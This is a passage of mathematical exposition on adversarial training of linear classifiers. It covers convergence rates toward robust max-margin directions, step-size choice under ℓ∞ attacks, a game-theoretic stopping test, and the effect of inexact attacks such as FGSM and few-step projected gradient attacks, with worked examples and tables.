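The constant σ measures how strongly the support vectors pull w back toward the direction of u. Each unit vector perpendicular to u has a largest inner product with any support vector, and σ is the smallest of these values over all such unit vectors. The theorem assumes that the support vectors span the whole space, in which case σ is positive for almost every dataset. If w has a component w_⊥ perpendicular to u, some support vector's inner product with w_⊥ is at most −σ‖w_⊥‖_2. That support vector's coefficient in the gradient grows exponentially with ‖w_⊥‖_2, and it pulls w back. The attack never opposes this pull, because it subtracts a multiple of w, and so also of w_⊥. This bounds ‖w_⊥‖_2 by (1 + ln n)/σ + 20.

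At a fixed radius, ‖w‖_2 grows like ln t/(γ_2 − ε), so the directional error is of order

(γ_2 − ε)/ln t.

This rate is still logarithmic. Clean training has the same formula with ε = 0, and the remainder tends to the same limit in both cases because the attack's contribution to it, εw_⊥/‖w‖_2, tends to zero as w grows. Adversarial training therefore improves only the constant. At ε = 0.9γ_2, its error after t steps is eventually a tenth of clean training's, and clean training would need about t¹⁰ steps to match it.

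The clean loss also falls much faster in adversarial training. For the exponential loss, it equals the worst-case loss times exp(−ε‖w‖_2). At a fixed radius, it therefore falls roughly like t^(−γ_2/(γ_2 − ε)), compared with 1/t in clean training. At ε = 0.9γ_2 that is t^(−10). This explains why Charles and colleagues saw the clean loss fall faster in adversarial training than in clean training. Most of the gain comes from the larger norm of the weights, so it doesn't mean that the classifier has improved by a similar amount.

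The theorem doesn't cover the running dataset, because z_1 is its only support vector and σ is zero. On this dataset the attack changes the exponent of ln t as well as the constant. Nothing holds the remainder w_⊥ at a nonzero value, and the attack keeps shrinking it. For small steps, the derivative of ‖w_⊥‖_2 with respect to ‖w‖_2 is about −(ε/(γ_2 − ε))‖w_⊥‖_2/‖w‖_2, so ‖w_⊥‖_2 falls like a power of ‖w‖_2 and the directional error is of order (ln t)^(−γ_2/(γ_2 − ε)). At ε = 0.45 the exponent is about −5.

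### Tuning the radius to the number of steps

The factor γ_2 − ε in the error suggests training at a radius just below γ_2. How close one should go depends on how long training will run. The simplest case is a single signed example of length 1, so that γ_2 = 1. With the exponential loss, a start at zero and very small steps, w moves straight along the example, and its length at time t (steps × step size) is

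‖w‖_2 = ln(1 + (1 − ε)²t)/(1 − ε).

At time 10⁶ this gives:

| Distance to the limit, γ_2 − ε | Length of w |
|---|---|
| 1 (clean training) | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 462 |
| 0.002 | 805 |
| 0.0001 | 100 |

If the radius is far below γ_2, the worst-case loss soon becomes small, and w then grows only logarithmically. If the radius is very close to γ_2, the loss stays large, but the attack cancels nearly all of each step. After t steps, w is largest when the radius is about 2/√t below γ_2. At that distance, the steps have not shrunk much by the end of training, and w grows to about 0.8√t.

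Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For a total of T steps, they set γ_2 − ε to about

(n^(1+1/σ) ln²T/(ηT))^(1/2),

and the directional error after T steps is then of order 1/√T, up to logarithms. For an error of δ this takes on the order of 1/δ² steps, while clean training needs a number exponential in 1/δ. (The theorem prints the distance with ln T instead of ln²T, and at that value the lower bound on ‖w‖_2 is not positive. The version with ln²T works if one multiplies it by a constant above 1. The theorem also bounds one minus the cosine of the angle by 1/√T, which by itself would give an error of only T^(−1/4), but a tighter estimate in the last step of the proof gives 1/√T.)

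This rate is hard to use because it requires knowing γ_2 to within about 1/√T. If the chosen radius exceeds γ_2, the weights converge to a finite minimiser instead. For ℓ2 attacks, computing γ_2 that accurately means solving the support vector machine problem, whose solution is already the direction that training is meant to find. The factor n^(1+1/σ) can also be very large. With 100 examples and σ = 0.1 it is 10²², and the prescribed radius is positive only when T exceeds that.

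Li and colleagues tested the ℓ2 case on the four examples from their ℓ∞ experiment, for which γ_2 = 1 and u = (0, 1). They ran 25,000 iterations of clean training with step size 1 and of adversarial training at ε = 0.95 with step size 0.1. Adversarial training came much closer to the direction u, its weight vector grew much longer, and its clean loss fell far faster. Integrating the training equations for these data gives final angles from u of roughly 6° for clean training and under 2° for adversarial training. The smaller step size, if anything, put adversarial training at a disadvantage. But the radius ε was close to ideal for a run of this length. With t = 2,500 (the number of iterations times the step size), the 2/√t rule puts ε 0.04 below γ_2, and they set it 0.05 below. The experiment therefore shows close to the largest speed-up, in a case where γ_2 was known in advance.

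### Directional error under ℓ∞ attacks

For general ℓ_q attacks, the theorem of Li and colleagues bounds one minus the cosine of the angle by a term of order ln n/ln t, which makes the directional error of order 1/√(ln t). Feng and Paudice later improved this for ℓ∞ attacks and the logistic loss to

ln ln t / ln t,

for any constant step size.

The weights grow at least like ln t/γ(ε) along u(ε), so everything depends on the remainder, which the earlier comparison with a reference point on u(ε) bounds only by order √(ln t). The refined proof chooses a reference point with a perpendicular part of its own. Once w is long, adding a perpendicular vector r multiplies the loss of each support vector by a factor exp(−p_i(r)), where p_i(r) is the change in its worst-case product. Gradient descent then works on the remainder roughly as if it were minimising

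F(r) = Σ_i exp(−p_i(r)), summed over the support vectors.

If F has a minimiser, it can serve as the perpendicular part of the reference point. But F may approach its lowest value only as r goes to infinity. Feng and Paudice show that even then, a vector of length about ln ln T brings F within 1/ln T of that value. The reference point's excess loss at step t is then at most of order 1/(t ln T), and the total over T steps is bounded because the sum of 1/t is about ln T. The remainder can therefore drift only a bounded distance further from a vector of length ln ln T. The crude bound √(ln t) covers the early steps, up to about exp((ln ln T)²), where it reaches ln ln T.

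### The slow case worked by hand

The running dataset at ε = 1/4 shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. Both weights are positive after the first step, so the attack moves the examples to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The worst-case products are w_1/4 and (w_1 + w_2)/4. With the exponential loss and very small steps, the weights follow

dw_1/dt = ¼(exp(−w_1/4) + exp(−(w_1 + w_2)/4)),
dw_2/dt = ¼ exp(−(w_1 + w_2)/4).

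Only the second example pushes w_2 up, and nothing pushes it down. Here F(r) is 1 + exp(−r_2/4) for positive r_2, which has no minimiser. Writing A = exp(w_1/4) and B = exp(w_2/4) simplifies the equations to

dA/dt = (1 + 1/B)/16, dB/dt = 1/(16A).

A grows at a rate between 1/16 and 1/8, so A is of order t and w_1 = 4 ln A grows like 4 ln t. B then grows at a rate of order 1/t, so B grows like ln t and w_2 = 4 ln B grows like 4 ln ln t. The limiting direction is (1, 0), so the directional error is about w_2/w_1, or ln ln t/ln t. Feng and Paudice prove the same growth for the logistic loss with any constant step size, and show that the ratio of the directional error to ln ln t/ln t tends to 1.

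For a start at zero the equations even have an exact solution. Dividing one by the other and integrating gives w_1 = w_2 + 4(B − 1), and the time at which B takes a given value is

t = 16(B − 1) exp(B − 1).

All three quantities follow from this:

| Training time (steps × step size) | Worst-case loss | Attack-norm margin | Angle between w and (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.015 | 0.440 | 17.5° |
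| 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.457 | 11.6° |
| 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.467 | 8.8° |

The loss falls like 16/t. The margin is above the training radius of 0.25 from the first step on, and by time 10³ it exceeds 0.417, the margin of the classifier that clean training converges to. However, the angle between the classifier and its limit is about two and a half times as large as the corresponding angle in clean training at the same times. By the formula, it would reach 1° only at about t = 10¹⁴⁵. To find u(ε) itself, solving the quadratic programme is the better method, unless one changes the optimiser's steps so that they do not shrink with the loss.

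The slow rate also depends on the radius ε. On this dataset, the difference between w_2 and its share in the limit direction grows without bound only at ε = 1/4, the smallest radius at which the limit is (1, 0). Below 1/4, this difference stays bounded. At ε = 0.3, w_2 settles at about 5.5 while w_1 grows like 5 ln t, so the error is of order 1/ln t, and the angle at t = 10⁹ is about 3.5°. A small change in ε can therefore matter more than the difference between the two proven rates. At t = 10⁹, 1/√(ln t) is 0.22 and ln ln t/ln t is 0.15, ignoring the unknown constants in both rates.

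## Choosing the step size and checking convergence

With a constant step size, gradient descent slows down because its steps shrink along with the loss. In clean training, one can counter this by choosing a larger constant or by dividing each step by the current loss. Under ℓ∞ attacks, choosing a larger constant can fail at every step size, and dividing by the loss has weaker guarantees than under other attacks.

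### Large constant steps

In clean training, once the loss is falling steadily, a step size ten times as large lowers it about as much as ten times as many steps. But a large step size can make the loss rise early in training. Feng and Paudice restate a 2024 theorem by Wu and colleagues on clean logistic regression with examples of length at most 1. By this theorem, with any constant step size, the loss eventually stops rising, at a point that depends on the step size and the data. If the total number of steps T is large enough and fixed in advance, a suitable step size of order T brings the final loss down to order 1/T², up to logarithms. For step sizes up to 1, the guarantee is only 1/T.

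Neither statement carries over to ℓ∞ attacks. For every radius ε between 0 and 2 and every T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset with a single example on which the worst-case logistic loss after T steps is at least ln(1 + ε/192), whatever the step size. If training on this dataset goes on for ever, the loss rises infinitely often. The signed example is

z = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small inputs.

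Its Euclidean length is √5 for every T. The radius is admissible because γ_∞ = 2. The small inputs are below ε, so the robust max-margin direction puts all its weight on the first input, and γ(ε) = 2 − ε. The problem looks easy if judged by this length and margin.

The small weights cause the difficulty. At w = 0 the attack has no effect, so the first step raises the first weight to η and each small weight to η/(2q). From then on, the attack outweighs the data on the small inputs. The second step lowers each small weight by almost ηε, which makes it negative. The attack then changes sign, and the third step raises the weight by slightly more than ηε. The small weights continue to jump back and forth across zero.

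Each jump is harmless on its own, but there are q² of them. The small weights together lower the worst-case product by about ηεq/2 = 2ηεT² even after the first step, when they are smallest. The first weight can raise that product by at most 4ηT in T steps. Since εT is above 64, the decrease is more than 30 times the largest possible increase. The attack therefore keeps succeeding, the example's coefficient in the gradient stays close to 1, and the jumps keep their full size.

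Both quantities are proportional to η, so changing the step size does not change which is larger. The only way to avoid this is to use a step size below roughly 4 ln(32εT³)/(εT²), which is small enough for the coefficient to adjust in time. But then the first weight hardly changes in T steps, and the worst-case product cannot exceed 64 ln(3T)/(εT).

The constant in the theorem is small, about 0.005 at ε = 1, because it has to cover values of T just above 64. For longer runs, the same proof gives a much larger lower bound on the loss. At ε = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and is still at least 0.47 after 1,000 steps on the dataset built for 1,000 steps, and at least 0.66 after 10,000 steps on the dataset built for 10,000.

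The example already has about 286 million inputs at T = 65, but the same mechanism appears at ordinary sizes. The earlier signed example has one input of 1 and 9,999 inputs of 0.01. Training on it at ε = 0.5 with η = 1 raises the worst-case loss from 0.69 to 24 after one step and 2,473 after two, and the loss is still 122 after three. One step of clean training with the same step size lowers the clean loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

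### Why the loss keeps rising, and why it still tends to zero

The infinitely many rises follow from comparing the weights before and after a pair of jumps. Late in training the coefficient c of the example is small and nearly the same from one step to the next. A small weight that starts positive falls by ηc(ε − 1/q) and then rises by ηc(ε + 1/q), so it ends up higher by 2ηc/q. In the same two steps the first weight gains 2ηc(2 − ε). The worst-case product changes by

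2ηc((2 − ε)² − (εq − 1)).

This is negative because εq is above 256T, so the two steps raise the loss. The step size only scales the change. On the example with 10,000 inputs at ε = 0.5, the corresponding comparison is 0.25 against about 49, so the loss rises infinitely often there too, at any constant step size. Feng and Paudice point out that these rises also occur between points where the loss is differentiable, so they don't come from the choice of slope at a zero weight. A rising loss under an ℓ∞ attack therefore doesn't prove that the step size is too large.

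None of this contradicts their other result, that on any fixed dataset the worst-case loss falls like 1/t up to logarithms. The constant in that rate depends on the dataset, and here it depends on the number of inputs. The small weights never lower the worst-case product by more than ηε²q² in total. At every step where the attack still succeeds, the coefficient is at least 1/2, so the first weight gains at least η(2 − ε)/2. It never loses ground. The attack can therefore succeed at no more than about

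2ε²q²/(2 − ε)²

steps, and η has cancelled. For the constructed dataset this number is of order T⁴, far beyond the T steps available. For the example with 10,000 inputs it is about 20,000.

A small step size avoids the early explosion but doesn't save time. At η = 0.0004, the small weights can lower the worst-case product on that example by at most about 1. But the first weight grows by at most 0.0002 per step, so bringing the worst-case product up to 1 takes at least 10,000 steps.

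This problem doesn't arise under ℓ2 attacks. The attack moves an example by a Euclidean distance of ε however many inputs the example has, and the loss bound of Charles and colleagues doesn't contain the number of inputs.

Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, is a common guide to the step size η. On a smooth loss, gradient descent is guaranteed to reduce the loss while the sharpness stays below 2/η. In clean full-batch training of neural networks, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and then oscillates around it. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and a squared loss, and found that under attack the sharpness first rose and then oscillated with a falling trend. The falling trend did not appear when they replaced the attack with small random perturbations of the loss. They computed sharpness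 with the adversarial examples held fixed, as is usual. For a linear classifier, sharpness computed this way tends to zero as the loss does, even on the dataset where the loss rises infinitely often, because it doesn't account for the attack's changes of sign, so low sharpness is a poor reason to increase the step size.

### Normalised steps as a game

Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Mathematical Programming* in 2025, analyse normalised steps, which are divided by the current loss, by treating adversarial training as a repeated game. A learner chooses w. One opponent chooses example weights a_i, which are non-negative and sum to one, and further opponents choose a perturbation for each example. The same signed perturbation is worst for every example, so a single δ with ‖δ‖_q ≤ ε can stand for all of them. The learner tries to raise, and the opponents to lower, the payoff

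(Σ_i a_i z_i − δ)·w − ½‖w‖_2².

For fixed a and δ, the learner's best choice is w = Σ_i a_i z_i − δ, and the payoff is half the squared length of this vector. The opponents therefore choose a and δ to make the vector as short as possible, which gives the point of the enlarged hull nearest the origin. At equilibrium the learner plays γ(ε)u(ε), so solving the game is the same problem as finding the limit of adversarial training.

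A player's regret is the difference between its total payoff over T rounds and what its best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Let C_T be the sum of all the players' regrets divided by T, and let w̄ be the learner's average choice. By a standard lemma, the payoff that w̄ guarantees against any opponents is within C_T of what any other w guarantees. A vector w guarantees its smallest worst-case product minus ½‖w‖_2². Compare w̄ with the vector of the same length along u(ε). The quadratic terms cancel, and dividing by the length gives

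robust margin of w̄ ≥ γ(ε) − C_T/‖w̄‖_2.

Low average regret therefore means a robust margin close to the maximum.

It remains to connect the game with gradient descent. Let F be the worst-case exponential loss. Its negative gradient divided by F is exactly Σ_i a_i z_i − δ, where a_i is proportional to exp(−z_i·w) and δ is the worst perturbation for the current w. This is the learner's best response to opponents who react to the sum of its past moves. The update

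w(t+1) = w(t) − ½ ∇F(w(t))/F(w(t))

adds half of this response at each step. So w(T) points in the same direction as the learner's average choice, and the margin bound applies to it.

The convergence rate depends on how fast total regret grows. The learner incurs regret when the example weights or the perturbation change between rounds. The regret of the player who chooses the example weights includes a negative term that offsets the effect of changes in those weights. To bound the effect of changes in the perturbation, Wang and colleagues use the curvature of the attack ball. If 1 < q ≤ 2, a small turn of w moves the worst perturbation only slightly. Since w grows in proportion to t, each step turns it by at most order 1/t, and the squares of these changes have a finite sum. Total regret therefore stays bounded, so average regret falls like 1/T.

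For these attack norms, the robust margin therefore approaches γ(ε) at a rate of order ln n/T, where n is the number of examples, plus a term for the attack's movement. This term doesn't depend on the number of inputs d at q = 2, but it grows towards a multiple of d/(q − 1)² as q approaches 1. The bound on the directional error is the square root of the bound on the margin, so it is of order 1/√T.

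### Momentum

Wang and colleagues also analyse a version with Nesterov's momentum, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights. It keeps a second vector m, which starts at zero like w. Step t consists of four operations:

- look ahead to ŵ = w + 2m/(t − 1), or ŵ = w at the first step;
- find the worst perturbations for ŵ;
- add −(t/2) ∇F(ŵ)/F(ŵ) to m;
- add 2m/(t + 1) to w.

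(The printed algorithm computes the perturbations for the new w, which does not exist yet at that point. The proof uses ŵ.)

With momentum and 1 < q ≤ 2, the margin gap shrinks like ln n/T², with an added term for the attack's movement, and the directional error shrinks like 1/T. For finite q above 2, the attack ball is too flat in places for the curvature argument, so the proof uses only the fact that the perturbation cannot leave the ball. The guaranteed rate then drops to 1/T, with a factor that grows with the number of inputs. The analysis gives no rate for q above 2 without momentum.

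All of these results assume the exponential loss, exact attacks and examples of Euclidean length at most 1. Without momentum, the attack radius must also be below half the attack-norm margin of the Euclidean max-margin classifier. With momentum, it must be at most a third of that margin. For an ℓ2 attack on the running dataset, these limits are 0.28 and 0.186.

These limits can probably be removed, because the proofs use them only to show that w grows steadily along the Euclidean max-margin direction. The vector Σ_i a_i z_i − δ has a component of at least γ(ε) along u(ε) at every admissible radius. Replacing the Euclidean direction with u(ε) would therefore extend the argument to all those radii, though the constants would get worse as γ(ε) approaches zero.

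### Normalised steps under ℓ∞ attacks

The theorems do not cover ℓ∞ attacks, for which a fast method would be most desirable. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is ε sign(w). When a weight crosses zero, the corresponding coordinate of the perturbation jumps by 2ε, however small the step, so the curvature argument fails.

A cruder argument, similar to the Perceptron convergence proof, still gives a convergence rate for every attack norm. Let v = Σ_i a_i z_i − δ be the normalised step direction, and let G bound its Euclidean length. Suppose training starts at w = 0 and uses a constant normalised step size η. The argument then needs only three facts.

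First, v·u(ε) is at least γ(ε), so after T steps w has advanced by at least ηγ(ε)T along u(ε).

Second, v·w is the average of the worst-case products, weighted by a_i. The weights are so concentrated on the smallest products that this average exceeds the minimum by at most ln n. The minimum is at most γ(ε)‖w‖_2 by the definition of γ(ε), so v·w is at most γ(ε)‖w‖_2 + ln n.

Third, a step adds 2ηv·w + η²‖v‖_2² to the squared length of w. By the second fact, step t lengthens w by at most ηγ(ε) plus (2 ln n + ηG²)/(2γ(ε)t). The sum of the 1/t terms over T steps grows only like ln T.

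So the length of w exceeds its advance along u(ε) by a logarithmic amount, while both grow in proportion to T. This gives

‖w/‖w‖_2 − u(ε)‖_2² ≤ (G² + 2 ln n/η)(1 + ln T) / (γ(ε)²T).

The directional error is thus at most of order √(ln T/T). This also holds for exact ℓ∞ attacks and at any admissible radius. Raising η far above 2 ln n/G² does not improve the bound much, because the G² term does not shrink as η grows.

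The running dataset at ε = 1/4 shows how much this helps. With a constant step size the angle to the limit (1, 0) would reach 1° only at about time 10¹⁴⁵. With small normalised steps the first weight grows like s/4, where s is the number of steps times the normalised step size. The second weight is 4 ln B, where

B + ln B = 1 + s/16.

The second weight therefore grows only like 4 ln s, and the angle reaches 1° at about s = 5,300, or after about 5,300 steps of size 1. The general bound is much looser. At s = 1,000, it guarantees an angle of at most 27°, while the true angle is 3.7°.

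Under ℓ∞ attacks, G can be as large as the length of the longest example plus ε√d, so it can also grow with the number of inputs d. On the dataset of Feng and Paudice, normalised steps don't help within the first T steps. They correspond to a coefficient of 1 throughout, so the small weights jump at full size and the attack still succeeds after T steps. But the jumps stay bounded while the first weight grows linearly, so the direction converges at a rate of 1/t once t is large compared with √d.

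An implementation should compute the weights a_i directly, after subtracting the smallest z_i·w from all the products. Computing F and then dividing by it fails once F underflows to zero, which happens in double precision at about s = 12,000 on the running dataset.

### Is adversarial training faster than clean training?

The exponential advantage that Charles and colleagues and Li and colleagues found for adversarial training is over clean gradient descent at a constant step size. Wang and colleagues list the faster rates that others had proved for clean gradient descent with better step sizes, which allow a comparison on equal terms:

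| Steps | Margin gap, clean training | Margin gap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 1/ln T | 1/ln T at a fixed radius; about 1/√T for ℓ2 with a tuned radius |
| normalised | ln n/T | ln n/T for 1 < q ≤ 2 |
| normalised, with momentum | ln n/T² | ln n/T² for 1 < q ≤ 2; 1/T for finite q > 2 |

Adversarial training has no advantage in the second and third rows. Wang and colleagues present the matching rates as good news for adversarial training, since the earlier slow rates had left open whether it converges more slowly than clean training. The two columns generally measure progress towards different classifiers, except under ℓ2 attacks.

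For ℓ2 attacks, tuning the radius keeps the steps from shrinking. Normalising the steps in clean training does the same, without the attack cancelling part of each step. On the single signed example of length 1, the best radius tabulated earlier gives weights of length 805 at time 10⁶. Clean training with normalised steps gives weights of length 10⁶ by the same time, and it doesn't require knowing γ_2.

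On the four examples from the ℓ2 experiment by Li and colleagues, 25,000 gradient steps with a constant step size left clean training about 6° from the limit (0, 1) and adversarial training less than 2° from it. With normalised steps of size 1, the second weight in clean training equals the number of steps and the first settles at about 1.08, so the angle falls below 2° after just over 30 steps. Adding the ℓ2 attack at ε = 0.95 slows normalised training because the weights then grow by about 0.05 per step, and getting within 2° takes roughly 500 steps.

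Adversarial training converges faster than clean gradient descent with a constant step size, but not faster than a well-chosen clean method. The reason to train adversarially is therefore to obtain u(ε) rather than to converge sooner.

Steepest descent on clean data, in the matching norm, is an alternative to adversarial training when the goal is a dual-norm max-margin classifier. The norm affects the rate here too. For ℓ_r with 1 < r ≤ 2, Wang and colleagues prove a margin gap of order ln n/((r − 1)T) with normalised steps. This theorem excludes coordinate descent, which matches ℓ∞ attacks and has r = 1, but the older guarantee of order (ln n + ln T)/√T, which they recover in the same framework, covers it.

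### A stopping test

The rates above are for the worst case, but the game also lets us check convergence in a particular run. The robust margin of the learner's current w is a lower bound on γ(ε), and the opponents' side of the game gives an upper bound.

Take any non-negative example weights a_i that sum to one, and let m = Σ_i a_i z_i be the weighted mean of the signed examples. For any unit vector u and any δ with ‖δ‖_q ≤ ε,

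min_i z_i·u − ε‖u‖_p ≤ m·u − δ·u ≤ ‖m − δ‖_2.

The first inequality holds because a minimum is at most a weighted average and δ·u is at most ε‖u‖_p. Choosing the δ nearest to m shows that γ(ε) is at most D, the Euclidean distance from m to the attack ball of radius ε around the origin. For an ℓ2 attack, D is ‖m‖_2 − ε, or zero if that is negative. For an ℓ∞ attack, D is the Euclidean length of m after every coordinate is moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. If D is zero, the radius is inadmissible.

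Let ρ be the robust margin of the current w and g = D − ρ the gap between the two bounds. To turn the gap into a directional error, apply the first inequality to w/‖w‖_2 with the optimal a and δ. For these, m − δ is the nearest point of the enlarged hull, γ(ε)u(ε). Hence ρ is at most γ(ε) times the cosine of the angle between w and u(ε). The squared directional error is 2 minus twice this cosine, so

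‖w/‖w‖_2 − u(ε)‖_2² ≤ 2(γ(ε) − ρ)/γ(ε) ≤ 2g/γ(ε).

γ(ε) is unknown during training, but ρ can replace it when ρ is positive. A slightly sharper form uses only ρ and D, which are both available. Since γ(ε) is at most D, the cosine of the angle is at least ρ/D.

Any weights on the examples give a valid bound. A natural choice is a_i proportional to exp(−z_i·w), the weights that the gradient of the exponential loss already uses. The test then takes about as much computation as one gradient step on the full dataset.

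On the running dataset at ε = 1/4, training with a constant step size gives w ≈ (17.7, 5.57) at time 10³. The worst-case products are w_1/4 = 4.42 and (w_1 + w_2)/4 = 5.81. The smaller product divided by the length of w, 18.54, is ρ = 0.2384. The example weights are 0.801 and 0.199, so the weighted mean is m = (0.5, 0.2997). Moving both coordinates of m towards zero by 0.25 gives (0.25, 0.0497), whose length is D = 0.2549. The gap D − ρ is 0.0165. The ratio ρ/D is 0.935, so w is at most 20.7° from u(ε), and the true angle is 17.5°.

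The same calculation at other times, and with normalised steps, gives:

| Steps | Time (steps × step size) | ρ | D | Guaranteed angle | True angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 10³ | 0.2384 | 0.2549 | 20.7° | 17.5° |
| constant | 10⁶ | 0.2449 | 0.2511 | 12.7° | 11.6° |
| constant | 10⁹ | 0.2471 | 0.2504 | 9.4° | 8.8° |
| normalised | 10³ | 0.2495 | 0.2500 | 3.9° | 3.7° |
| normalised | 10⁴ | 0.24999 | 0.25000 | 0.60° | 0.59° |

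At time 10⁹, the worst-case loss with constant steps is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The test still allows an error in direction of up to 9.4°, although it shows that the robust margin is within about 1.3% of its maximum. Because of the square root in the bound, a small loss of margin allows a much larger error in direction. Someone who only needs the margin can therefore stop far earlier than someone who needs u(ε) itself. If the training points only need to withstand attacks of radius ε, training can stop as soon as ρ is positive.

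With normalised steps from w = 0, the vector w(T)/(ηT) is an average of points in the enlarged hull, so its length is at least γ(ε). This gives an upper bound on γ(ε) that is even easier to compute. At time 10³ on the running dataset, the bound is 0.2505, and using it makes the guaranteed angle 5.3° instead of 3.9°.

If the gap stops shrinking, the cause may be the example weights rather than w. Large steps can make the weights swing between examples, and averaging them over recent steps often gives a tighter bound. The quadratic programme for u(ε) gives the best possible weights, for which D equals γ(ε). A dataset with a single example has only one possible weighting, so D equals γ(ε) from the start and any remaining gap comes from w.

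The test also adapts to other optimisers. For steepest descent in the ℓ_r norm, one divides the smallest worst-case product by ‖w‖_r and measures the distance from m to the attack ball in the dual norm. These two numbers bracket γ(ε, r). When r = 1 or r = ∞, a small gap between them shows that the margin is close to its maximum but doesn't identify the limiting direction, because several directions can attain that maximum.

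## What an inexact attack does to the limit

The limits derived so far assume that the attack finds the worst perturbation of every example at every training step. Attacks on neural networks usually don't. On a linear classifier, one gradient step is enough to find the worst perturbation, so an attack is inexact only because of how it is designed. For example, it may take too few steps, take steps that are too small, or start from a random point.

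### One gradient step is exact

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input x_i is −c_i y_i w, where c_i is positive. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This subtracts ε sign(w) from the signed example, which is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its Euclidean length before taking the step, so it subtracts εw/‖w‖_2, the worst ℓ2 perturbation.

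Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is exact whenever the input gradient is constant throughout the attack ball. FGSM is also exact for a linear classifier, whose gradient varies across the ball in length but not in direction, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign.

For neural networks, the direction can vary a great deal. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255, its accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become so curved near the images that FGSM no longer found harmful perturbations, which cannot happen with a linear classifier.

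### Attacks that are exact for a smaller set

Many inexact attacks are exact for a smaller set of perturbations, and then the earlier theory applies to that set. Let S be a bounded, closed, convex set that contains −δ whenever it contains δ, and write

h(w) = max over δ in S of δ·w.

For the ℓ_q ball of radius ε, h(w) is ε‖w‖_p. Symmetry ensures that the same set describes the perturbations of signed examples for both labels. If the attack always picks the δ in S that attains h(w), training converges to the direction that maximises

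min_i (z_i·w − h(w)) / ‖w‖_2,

provided that the maximum, γ_S, is positive. This direction is the robust max-margin direction of S.

For the exponential loss and very small steps, this follows from the earlier argument for ℓ_q balls. That argument requires only that each perturbation be the worst one in the set for the current w. The negative logarithm of the loss rises by at least γ_S for each unit of distance the weights travel. With n examples and weights that start at zero, the ratio above is therefore at least γ_S − ln n/‖w‖_2.

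The set an attack searches need not be convex. A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull, so an attack that is exact for the set is also exact for the hull.

### Too few steps

The projected gradient attack takes K sign steps of size a and, after each one, clips the perturbation back to the ball of radius ε. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that it can start at the original input or at a random point of the ball, and that more steps bring it closer to the worst perturbation. On a linear classifier the sign of the gradient never changes between steps. Starting from the centre, the attack therefore moves every coordinate by a in the harmful direction at each step until it reaches the limit ε. It is exact for the ℓ∞ ball with the effective radius

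min(Ka, ε),

and training converges to u(min(Ka, ε)). Once Ka reaches ε, further steps change nothing. The same formula holds for ℓ2 attacks with normalised gradient steps of length a.

Suppose that, on the running dataset, the intended radius is 0.2 but the attack takes only two sign steps of 0.05. The effective radius is then 0.1, so the limit is (8, 3) instead of (6, 1), a turn of 11°. The attack-norm margin falls from 0.464 to 0.432. At the intended radius of 0.2, the robust margin of (8, 3) is 0.298, only about 2% below the maximum of 0.304.

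The loss of margin can be much larger in high dimension. In the signed example with one input of 1, 9,999 inputs of 0.01 and an intended radius of 0.05, an exact attack leads to an attack-norm margin of 1, while a single sign step of 0.005 leads to a margin of 0.029. That margin is smaller than the intended radius, so the final classifier fails under the attack that training was meant to resist.

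### A fixed fraction of the worst case

An attack that always returns φ times the worst perturbation, with φ between 0 and 1, is exact for radius φε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion in effect used φ = 7/8 when they shortened the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With training stopped early, accuracy under a strong attack of radius 8/255 rose from 36% to 45%. This gain comes from the network's curvature, because a shorter step stays where the linear approximation is better. For a linear classifier, shortening the step only reduces the effective radius.

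An attack can also achieve a fraction φ of the worst reduction in z_i·w with a perturbation that points in a different direction from the worst one, and then φ does not determine the limit. Suppose the only signed example is (1, 0), and the attack can move it a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. Let the perturbation have a component of length 0.25 opposite to w and one of length 0.433 perpendicular to w, always on the same side. This perturbation uses the full radius and achieves half the worst reduction.

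Once the direction of w settles, the attacked example must be parallel to w, so the components of the example and the perturbation perpendicular to w must cancel. This happens when w is 25.7° from (1, 0). Exact attacks of radius 0.5 and 0.25 both lead to the direction (1, 0).

A weaker guarantee requires no assumption about the perturbation's direction. Suppose every perturbation lowers z_i·w by at least φε‖w‖_p and w still classifies all the attacked examples correctly. Then z_i·w exceeds φε‖w‖_p for every i, so no attack of radius φε can cause a training point to be misclassified. This holds at any step of training, whether or not the direction of w converges.

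### A limited number of coordinates

Consider an attack that may change at most k coordinates, each by up to ε. The worst choice is the k coordinates with the largest weights in absolute value, which lowers z_i·w by ε times the sum of those k absolute weights. The allowed perturbations do not form a convex set, but their convex hull has a simple description:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε and ‖δ‖_1 ≤ kε.

For k = 1 the first condition is redundant and the hull is the ℓ1 ball of radius ε. An ℓ∞ attack restricted to one coordinate is therefore equivalent to an unrestricted ℓ1 attack of the same radius, and it trains for robustness to the wrong norm. On the running dataset at ε = 0.2, it lowers the first coordinate of z_1 and leaves (0.3, 0.25), which gives the limit (6, 5):

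| Attack during training | Limiting direction | Attack-norm margin (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | 0.417 |
| one coordinate, ε = 0.2 | (6, 5) | 0.386 |
| both coordinates, effective radius 0.1 | (8, 3) | 0.432 |
| both coordinates, ε = 0.2 | (6, 1) | 0.464 |

Training against the restricted attack makes the classifier less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations than clean training does. Attacking the coordinate with the largest weight shifts weight to the other coordinates, but ℓ∞ robustness here requires concentrating weight on the first coordinate.

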